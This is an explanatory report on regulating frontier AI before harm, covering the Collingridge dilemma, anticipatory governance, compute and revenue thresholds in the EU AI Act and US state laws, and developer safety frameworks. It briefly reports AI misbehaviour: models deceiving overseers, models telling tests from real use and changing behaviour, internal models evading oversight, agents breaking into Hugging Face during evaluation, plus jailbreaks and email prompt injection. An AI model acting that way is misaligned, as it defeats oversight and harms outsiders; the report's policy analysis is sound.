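# Regulating advanced AI before it causes harm: rules, institutions and the record of earlier technologies

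## Why governments try to regulate a technology before it does harm

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Governments in Europe, North America and Asia have begun to write rules for the companies that train these models. Under many of these rules, a developer may have to test a model, report on it or publish a safety plan even if none of its products has ever hurt anyone. Lawmakers have long regulated aircraft, medicines and power stations this way, but they have rarely done so with software.

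*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early and influential statement of the reasoning, written by a group from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The group defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They judged that no model deployed at the time had reached that level, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

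They had several dangers in mind. A model might let a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon. It might find and exploit software flaws on a scale that cripples essential services, although they noted that the same skill could help defenders more than attackers if defenders patch the flaws first. It might also escape human control by deceiving its overseers or concealing what it does. They did not know whether models would develop that way, but thought it rash to rule it out.

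Developers cannot simply look for such capabilities and remove them. Overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared abruptly, though researchers dispute how to interpret this pattern. Users also find abilities after release, as when someone discovered that a model solves more problems if told to reason step by step. People also keep getting around safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker can even hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it leaks its owner's data.

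### Rules before harm and rules after it

An ex ante rule applies before harm occurs, such as a requirement to hold a licence before carrying passengers or to test a drug before selling it. An ex post rule applies afterwards, as when a court awards damages or a regulator fines a company for an injury it caused. Ex post rules have advantages. Regulators don't have to predict harms, harmless products reach the market without paperwork, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to take precautions that officials would not have thought to require.

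That reason weakens once the possible harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose an accident would cost society *H*, the developer can pay at most *W*, and a precaution would lower the probability of the accident from *p* to *q*. The precaution is worth (*p* − *q*) × *H* to society, but it saves the developer only (*p* − *q*) × min(*H*, *W*) in expected damages. For example, if the accident would cost $1 trillion, the developer has $50 billion, and the precaution cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%, then the precaution is worth $5 billion to society and saves the developer $250 million. If it costs $1 billion, it is well worth taking, but liability alone will not get the developer to take it.

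Damages also only remedy harm that money can repair. Money cannot bring back people killed in an engineered epidemic, and if people lost control of an AI system altogether, there might be no working court to hear the claim.

An AI model is also hard to withdraw once people have copied it. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its model LLaMA, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of the terms. A developer cannot recall a model the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car, because nobody can remove the file from every computer that holds it. Lawsuits may not help either, since whoever eventually misuses the file may be a criminal or a hostile government that the courts cannot reach.

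A rule can be ex ante even if the penalty comes after the breach. A duty to test is ex ante, for example, because a regulator can fine a developer that skips the test without waiting for harm to occur. Licensing goes further by requiring the developer to get permission before it acts.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

To prevent a harm, a government must have some idea what the harm is. David Collingridge based the classic objection to early regulation on this point in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

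In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), the environmental lawyer Edward Parson gives a separate cause for each half of the Collingridge dilemma. People learn a technology's effects late because those effects depend on the products people make with it and the habits they form around it. The technology gets harder to control because companies, workers and customers acquire a stake in keeping it as it is.

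Societies sometimes control a dangerous technology in time, although the dilemma, read literally, implies that they never do. Parson reviewed several decades of cases and found that the tension is real but varies greatly from case to case. Regulators cope when a new technology does harm through a familiar mechanism. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel, and chemists already know what burning fuel emits. Countries did begin to clean up cars, though only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. In nuclear power and aviation, control was strong even though knowledge of rare accidents was poor. A modest number of competent organisations ran the equipment, engineers added many layers of backup, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. Some risky research has also been controlled. Scientists called a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments before the 1975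 Asilomar conference, and the US government later suspended funding for studies that sought to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals.

Parson's hard cases include harms that work through a newly discovered mechanism, such as the destruction of ozone by chlorofluorocarbons, and technologies so loosely defined that a rule can easily target the wrong thing. He put artificial intelligence in the second group. He counted regulation that lags and then catches up as a success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems when the feared event is very rare, since people may simply have been lucky.

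Frontier AI fits on both sides of this division. As with nuclear power, few companies can train a leading model because it takes so much money and computing power. But the finished model is cheap to run and easy to copy, more like the $200 gene-editing kits that Parson uses as an example of a capability that spreads beyond anyone's supervision. If a model is much easier to control before release than afterwards, regulators have good reason to focus on the developer early.

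Collingridge proposed ways to cope with his dilemma, but according to Genus and Stirling, later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. He recommended making decisions that can be reversed if they prove mistaken, keeping several technical options open, and building systems that tolerate error. He also thought that many small installations leave more room to change course than a few huge ones. The same advice applies to laws, because a statute that is hard to amend also commits legislators before they know what effects a technology will have.

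A related difficulty is the "pacing problem", a term that Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) takes from the legal scholar Gary Marchant. In 2011 he described a growing gap between the speed of science and technology and the slow response of law and ethical oversight. Some products end up under rules written for their predecessors, and others under no rules. Chatham House adds that officials often know much less than the companies they regulate.

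The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma are different problems, although Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats them as, in a sense, one. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would have solved the pacing problem, but it still would not know what to put in the law while the technology was young.

### Governing by anticipation

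If governments understand a technology only after they have lost the chance to control it, one response is to try to understand it sooner and keep control for longer. This approach is called anticipatory governance. Guston (2014), in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, gives the usual definition, "a broad-based capacity extended through society" to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". He developed the idea partly from the early history of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative. Its three components are foresight, public engagement, and integration, which means getting scientists and engineers to reflect on the social side of their work while they are doing it.

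The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, has turned this into advice for governments. Its definition is more administrative. In the OECD's *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance* (2021), anticipatory governance means building strategic foresight into policy analysis, engagement and decision-making throughout government. Foresight here does not mean prediction. OECD guidance that draws on Guston describes it as asking about plausible futures in order to act in the present. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) then names five elements, and the OECD's *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies* matches each to AI:

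- Embedding values throughout the innovation process. For AI the reference point is the OECD's own AI Principles of 2019, updated in 2024.
- Foresight and technology assessment, for instance by tracking AI incidents and hazards in a public monitor.
- Engaging stakeholders and society while they can still influence the result.
- Agile and adaptive regulation, such as "sandboxes", in which firms try out new products under temporary legal arrangements while regulators learn what to change.
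- International cooperation in science and in setting norms.

A government could have all five of these capacities without having decided at what point a developer must stop. Reasonable people who value foresight still disagree about that point.

### Acting early or waiting

Chesterman (2023) sees the real question about emerging technologies as when to regulate them, not whether to. The case for regulating early rests on precaution, the principle that uncertainty about a grave harm does not justify leaving people unprotected. A government that regulates too strictly loses some benefits for a while but can relax the rules, whereas one that waits too long on a catastrophic risk may not get another chance. Parson accepts that officials would therefore sometimes have to impose controls before they know exactly which ones they need, then tighten or loosen them as they learn. He acknowledges the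 drawback that this would shift power from elected legislatures to technical experts.

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar names four conditions that favour acting early: the technology is progressing fast, the gap between discovery and wide use may be short, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people have some means of influencing them beforehand. He thinks AI meets all four. His best example of successful anticipation is discrimination by automated decision systems. Researchers warned of it early and proposed remedies, and the harm has so far been smaller than their writings might have led readers to fear. The example is plausible but hard to verify, because we don't know what would have happened without the warnings, and the harm could also have been small because the warnings overstated the danger.

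The opposing principle, "permissionless innovation", holds that people may build and try new things unless someone shows a compelling reason to stop them. Its advocates can point to a dismal record of forecasting. Lazar, who is on the other side, notes that writers predicted that online filter bubbles would trap everyone, that targeted advertising would turn people into puppets, and that synthetic text would wreck democratic institutions, but events proved far more complicated. Rules aimed at imaginary dangers still cost money. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, concede that premature rules may become hard to change, entrench the largest companies, and burden research that would make AI safer. If so, the asymmetry behind precaution is weaker than it looks, since strict rules may be nearly as hard to undo as the technology.

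Governments can also learn by waiting. In their 2025 essay *AI as a Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology usually takes a long time to move from the laboratory into products and services. On that view, society will see problems while they are small and can then write rules based on evidence. Lazar replies that AI has a shorter path from research to users. Google's founders needed about five years to bring their search algorithm from doctoral research to hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, a research result on predicting clicks could reach 700 million Facebook users within months. Today, a software update can put a new model into products that billions of people already use.

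The two camps disagree mainly on the factual question of whether the first clear evidence of a serious danger will be a small, recoverable harm that leaves enough time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor's slow diffusion may well allow that time for jobs or schooling, where the effects depend on millions of people changing how they work. It is less reassuring about weapons and cyberattacks, because an attacker needs only one copy of a capable model and doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

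Lazar proposes limiting how far ahead people try to look to a "technological horizon", the range of futures that they can understand reasonably well from present AI systems and institutions. Within it, an analyst can ask what hazards would follow *if* systems gained some specific ability, without forecasting how everything will turn out. AI agents that carry out long tasks unsupervised fall well within the horizon. Systems that would transform every sector of society are a harder case. For Lazar, it depends on whether those systems will resemble current ones and whether the world around them will look broadly as it does today. He thinks both conditions will hold, so he favours preparing now. Someone who expects either condition to fail should put less trust in any detailed rule written in advance.

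### Three building blocks

Much of the later debate on frontier AI started from the proposals of Anderljung and colleagues. They thought self-regulation was a useful first step but probably not enough, and asked governments for safety standards, a way to see what developers are doing, and a way to make them comply.

Standards state what a careful developer does, such as assessing a model for dangerous capabilities before release and letting outside experts examine it. Regulators learn what developers are doing through disclosure duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Compliance measures range from voluntary self-certification to a supervisory authority that can name offenders publicly, fine them or bar them from the market. The strictest option is to require a licence to release a frontier model. A government may even require a licence to develop one, because a thief can steal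 a model before release and a company may use it internally for months.

Licensing, standards and disclosure do not work well alone. A licensing office without standards has nothing to check applications against, so it must either approve everything or decide by instinct. Standards need reliable tests, and in 2023 no robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities existed. Designing them requires information about the newest models, most of which developers hold. Disclosure is useful only if the government also hires people who can judge what developers submit. An agency that lacks expertise comes to rely on the companies for its opinions. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions shift towards the interests of those it regulates.

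This dependence suggested that governments could start on standards and visibility at once, at modest cost and with some benefit for existing systems, and leave licensing until there was evidence of large-scale danger and gentler methods had failed. This sequence is a compromise between precaution and patience. It carries the risk Collingridge described, that the evidence needed to justify licensing a model may arrive after the model has spread.

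By December 2026 several governments had rules or commitments of this general kind.

| Where | Instrument | Date and status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applicable since 2 August 2025 |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
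| Illinois | State law on frontier AI | Agreed by December 2026 |
| United States (federal) | White House accord with six technology companies | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary |
| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services | In force since 15 August 2023 |

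## Which companies and models the rules cover

Legislators can decide which companies and models a frontier AI law covers based on how much computation a developer used to train a model, how big the company is, what the model can do in tests, or what people use it for. Most current laws start from training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), although the European Union started from use.

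The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by application, so a tool for screening job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter would not. Part of the Act still works this way. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* lists eight areas in which an AI system may count as "high-risk", including employment, education, law enforcement and border control. But thousands of applications can share one general-purpose model, and its ability to find software flaws is the same even if a customer bought it to sort CVs. Negotiators therefore added separate rules for the models themselves, as Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. His employer, the Future of Life Institute, had pushed for such a change since 2021.

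### The thresholds

The EU sets two thresholds for the compute used to train a model. According to the European Commission, a model that can generate language, or images from text, counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Its developer must then provide some documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses "systemic risk", and its developer must do more to test it and reduce its risks. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros.

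A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 compute threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel's members took up their posts in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026).

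Developers count their own training compute. Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's edition, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. According to Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, developers plan training runs carefully and allocate the compute upfront, so they should know early. Officials have more trouble checking these figures. In November 2026 several civil society groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

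American states set the compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's and added a test of the company's finances, so that the heaviest duties fall on rich developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same two tests in California's SB 53, the final version of New York's RAISE Act and a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed a federal law in its *Advanced AI Framework* that would combine the EU's compute threshold with a choice of two financial tests.

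| Rule | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation | None |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Developer's annual revenue of $500 million |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Over 10^26 FLOP | At least $100 million of compute for the model |
| Michigan HB 4668 (bill) | None | Over $5 million of compute for the model, and over $100 million for all the developer's models in the past 12 months |
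| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

### A worked example

A common approximation for training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

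Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of the American one. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Meta's Llama 3 405B is a real model of nearly this size. The Austrian regulator RTR put the model's training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports. Meta earns far more than $500 million a year, but this model alone would not bring it under SB 53.

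The tenfold gap greatly affects how many models are covered. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts rely on outsiders' estimates because developers of proprietary models seldom publish their training compute, so the true number above the American threshold may well be higher.

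### How a fixed threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. As developers spend more on training, more models cross it, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Developers also learn to get the same capability from less compute, so a dangerous ability can appear in a model below the threshold.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a tenfold fall takes ln 10 / ln *r* years. That is about 2.1 years at threefold a year and 1.3 years at sixfold. Suppose that today only a model above 10^26 FLOP could help a novice make a biological weapon. At the threefold rate, a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could do so in about two years. For most of that time, California's law would not have covered models below 10^26 FLOP that could also do so.

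The actual rate is uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months means a 2.8-fold fall each year, or a tenfold fall in 2.2 years, but across the interval a tenfold fall could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. They measured how well models predict text, which is at best a rough guide to whether a model can do something dangerous, and their data stop before the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024.

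The Commission can change the EU's threshold through a "delegated act", without a new act of parliament. France and Germany want a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have also supported a revision. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But by April it had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

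Raising the threshold would exclude older models, but it would also make it easier for an efficient new model to fall below it, so the Commission would have to rely more on its power to designate models. California has no equivalent power. An early draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but covering those developers would still have taken another law, and legislators dropped the reporting requirement. Anthropic's proposal would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

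### What training compute misses

In September 2024, the month California's governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a model called o1. OpenAI had trained it to reason before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses o1 as its main example. Dean Ball joined the White House science office before the paper was published. He and Ramakrishnan point out that o1 did much better than other leading models at mathematics and coding, and that the smaller o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, also beat many of them.

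Regulators can count the compute used for reinforcement learning. EU developers must include pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in their totals, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that people once assumed training after the initial text-prediction stage took about 1% of total compute, whereas industry observers in 2025 put it at 10 to 20%. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more capability than one used for predicting text, so two models with the same total could differ greatly in what they can do.

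A model like o1 also gives better answers when it computes for longer. That computation happens each time someone uses the model, so it doesn't count toward the training total. Running many copies of a small model together raises the same difficulty, because a hundred small models dividing up a task may accomplish more than one large model, even though each is below the threshold.

Developers can also stay under the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large model's ability with far less compute. New York legislators first included a separate test for distilled models in the RAISE Act, set at $5 million in compute costs, then removed it. CSIS thinks they realised that a rule naming one technique would miss later ones. In the EU, a smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the model it came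 from did. That rule is easy to apply when a company shrinks its own model, but harder when a rival has collected the outputs without permission and has no reason to admit it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions that a legislator would have to settle. Does a training run that crashes and restarts count twice? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all its running time count as training? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, is the new model covered too? These questions can be answered, but different states could answer them differently, and companies would have an incentive to plan their training runs around the answers.

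### Testing for the capability itself

A law could try to regulate dangerous capability directly instead of using compute as a stand-in for it. The EU formally does so already, since Article 51 classifies a model by its capabilities and uses compute only to presume what they are. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, if the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

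A capability test does not work well as the only trigger for regulation, because the developer would have to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to test the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also see a perverse incentive, because a company that never looks for a dangerous ability never triggers the law. The objection is weaker if a regulator does the testing, as it can under the EU's designation power, but the regulator then needs its own testers and access to the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a clearly dangerous capability might trigger some duties, if legislators draft the clause cautiously.

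### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have the law apply to large developers as organisations. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that a company's spending changes more slowly than its training methods and is easier for legislators without technical expertise to follow. A high threshold also exempts start-ups and lets a small agency concentrate on the five to ten American firms at the frontier.

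Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is closer to banking than to drug making. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because the company's later actions do not usually make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. None of these dangers comes from a property of a particular model.

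Regulating the company also removes the need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a report for each new model must specify which of these changes count. If the law applies to the company instead, it can require regular reports on everything the company is training or running, plus a report whenever the company makes a decision likely to bring a large jump in capability or risk.

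Defenders of model-based rules can fairly reply that spending is a proxy too. A company that spends a billion dollars is large but may not be building anything dangerous, while one that spends $200 million may be. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. His objection counts against any rule based on size, including a compute threshold. Michigan's drafters seem to have chosen their low figure of $5 million per model in response to this concern. CSIS thinks they had in mind R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reputedly cost only $6 million, although the total cost of the work that led to it seems to have been much higher.

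Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough once dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers, and that they have no very good answer then beyond investing heavily in making society more resilient. They still think frontier companies would need special rules, because new kinds of risk would appear at the frontier first. They worry less about companies splitting themselves into subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and with so few frontier developers, such a split would be easy to spot.

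The case for use-based rules is that a biased hiring tool does the same damage whether a large company or a start-up built it, and the employer who uses it often knows most about the setting. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply with HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI materially affected someone's access to jobs, credit or other services. They say that, read literally, it might have required an employer to write an assessment before posting a job advertisement on social media. This is a strong argument against broad drafting, but it doesn't show that narrower use-based rules are a mistake, and their own proposal leaves out narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims. Their better argument concerns the gravest risks. If a model has learned during training to deceive people, the customer who later uses it is in no position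 to find out, so someone has to inspect the model before anyone knows how it will be used. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a general-purpose model to a powerful jet engine that can go into many aircraft, civilian or military.

In practice the two approaches are merging. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use both the model's compute and the company's revenue to determine who is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a related hybrid, in which training one large model brings all of a company's risky activities under supervision, and call it a sensible intermediate step.

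### How bad a harm has to be

American state laws and bills set a high threshold for the harms that covered companies must guard against. According to CSIS, SB 53, the final RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the Massachusetts bill define catastrophe as about 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while Michigan's bill keeps an earlier figure of 100 deaths. SB 1047 had started with a threshold of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and also included other grave harm to public safety.

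The state laws also count only harm caused in certain ways. All of them cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits with little human control. SB 1047 did not include loss of control over the model. California added it in SB 53, and Illinois, Massachusetts and New York followed.

These definitions concern risks, so a duty can apply before any harm occurs. Anthropic, which follows California's definition, describes a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activities will materially contribute to such harm. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's draft federal bill uses similar figures for a court order to halt a model, namely more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The law firm adds that,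 judging by the incidents the leading developers have recently disclosed, no damages above $1 billion or widespread deaths have occurred so far.

The EU's list of harms is much wider. Its systemic risks include threats to fundamental rights as well as safety and loss of control, and its code of practice adds large-scale manipulation. A "serious incident" can be a single death, a serious cybersecurity breach, an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. CSIS compares this list with the American definitions of catastrophe, which is slightly unfair because the EU's list determines what a developer must report, while the American figures describe the disaster it must plan to prevent. Still, if a model helped criminals shut down a hospital network, causing ten deaths and $300 million in losses, the event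 would fit the EU's list but fall well short of the American figures.

### Open-weight, foreign and internal models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The EU exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, but they must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The American tests are based on compute and money, so publishing a model's weights does not affect whether the rules apply.

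Someone who modifies an open model rarely becomes responsible for it too. In the EU, this happens only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, itself a frontier-scale training run. The rule protects thousands of small developers who adapt models for harmless purposes. But a person who removes a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning also avoids a provider's duties, so the original developer has to consider that possibility before release.

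The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, under Article 2 as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). In late August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Such a request does not imply a breach. The American revenue tests could let a foreign developer with little revenue escape the main duties even if its model is very capable. A spending test would cover more of these developers in principle, but a state regulator would have to establish what a company in another country had spent.

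It is hardest to tell whether the rules cover models that a company uses only internally. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. The two positions are compatible when a model is intended for customers, since its developer must notify the Commission early. They are harder to reconcile when a company keeps the model for itself, perhaps to write its software or, in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, to trade on financial markets.

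Anthropic's definition, which it describes as consistent with existing state law, covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. A recent incident supports this broader wording because it showed that AI agents can harm an outsider when no customer is using them. In August 2026 the testing organisation METR reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills.

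## What developers must do about safety and what they must publish

Under most frontier AI laws, a covered company must write a safety framework, a plan stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers wrote the first ones voluntarily, starting with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve leading companies published or updated a framework in 2025. But when the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in November 2025, it listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

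### The parts of a framework

A framework is a set of if-then commitments, a term Holden Karnofsky popularised in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model can do some specified dangerous thing, then the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must hold the model back until they are. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on the commitment, because it requires little of the developer until a model has the capability.

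The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which outside experts drafted, gives the most detail on what developers must do about safety. A developer first names the risks and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm. For each main risk, it then sets measurable "tiers", which must be defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the current model can do, so that the developer always has a next tier to watch for. The developer must also estimate when it will reach that tier.

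The next step is testing, which includes question sets, practical tasks, attempts by hired attackers to misuse the model, and "uplift" studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model. Tests can underestimate a model if the testers prompt it badly, and safeguards can fail, so the developer has to add a safety margin. For example, if the dangerous level were solving half of a set of hacking tasks, the developer might act when a model solves a third.

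The framework also outlines the safeguards each tier triggers. The developer might filter the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, monitor its use, or give access only to vetted customers. None of this helps if someone steals the weights, so the developer must also state which kinds of thieves it is defending against. An example framework by METR sets a minimum of level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, which means the developer can withstand criminal gangs and insiders but not the best state hackers. The Code waives the security duties for any model weaker than one people can already download.

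Somebody then has to decide whether to go ahead. Under the Code's preferred arrangement, heads of research or product are responsible for managing the risks, a different executive monitors them, and a board committee oversees both. The monitoring executive must not also run the business that creates the risk.

### One threshold, from test to action

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model can reach Critical by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help.

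Suppose testers give a new OpenAI model 20 well-defended systems and it breaks into nine unaided. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the result and judges whether nine out of 20 counts as "many", whether the test systems resemble real ones, and whether the model could do better with more time or better tools. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, who decide under the oversight of a board committee. If they rate the model's capability High, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before release. If they rate it Critical, OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard.

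The "then" is fairly clear, but deciding whether the "if" has been met takes a lot of judgement, and outsiders can rarely check it. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to a restricted group in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies evaluated the model, but key parts of the risk assessment were redacted and nobody outside could rerun the main tests. They consider this the most cooperative disclosure currently available. They also cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a model could score below a threshold in testing when it has in fact crossed it.

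### What the three rules require

California and New York have made the voluntary framework a legal duty. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics. These include its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security of unreleased weights, internal governance, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lists the same topics but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each one.

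The EU's AI Act places only four broad duties on developers of models with systemic risk. CSIS lists these as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. The Code of Practice sets out the duties in more detail. Signing it is optional, and developers may show compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

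| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | How the developer approaches ten topics | How it handles the same ten, in detail | State-of-the-art methods, measurable tiers and safety margins |
| Condition for going ahead | None beyond the developer's own framework | None beyond the developer's own framework | The developer must find the risks acceptable |
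| For the public | Framework, plus a report with each new model | The same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| For the regulator | Regular summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | Full framework and a detailed report on each model |
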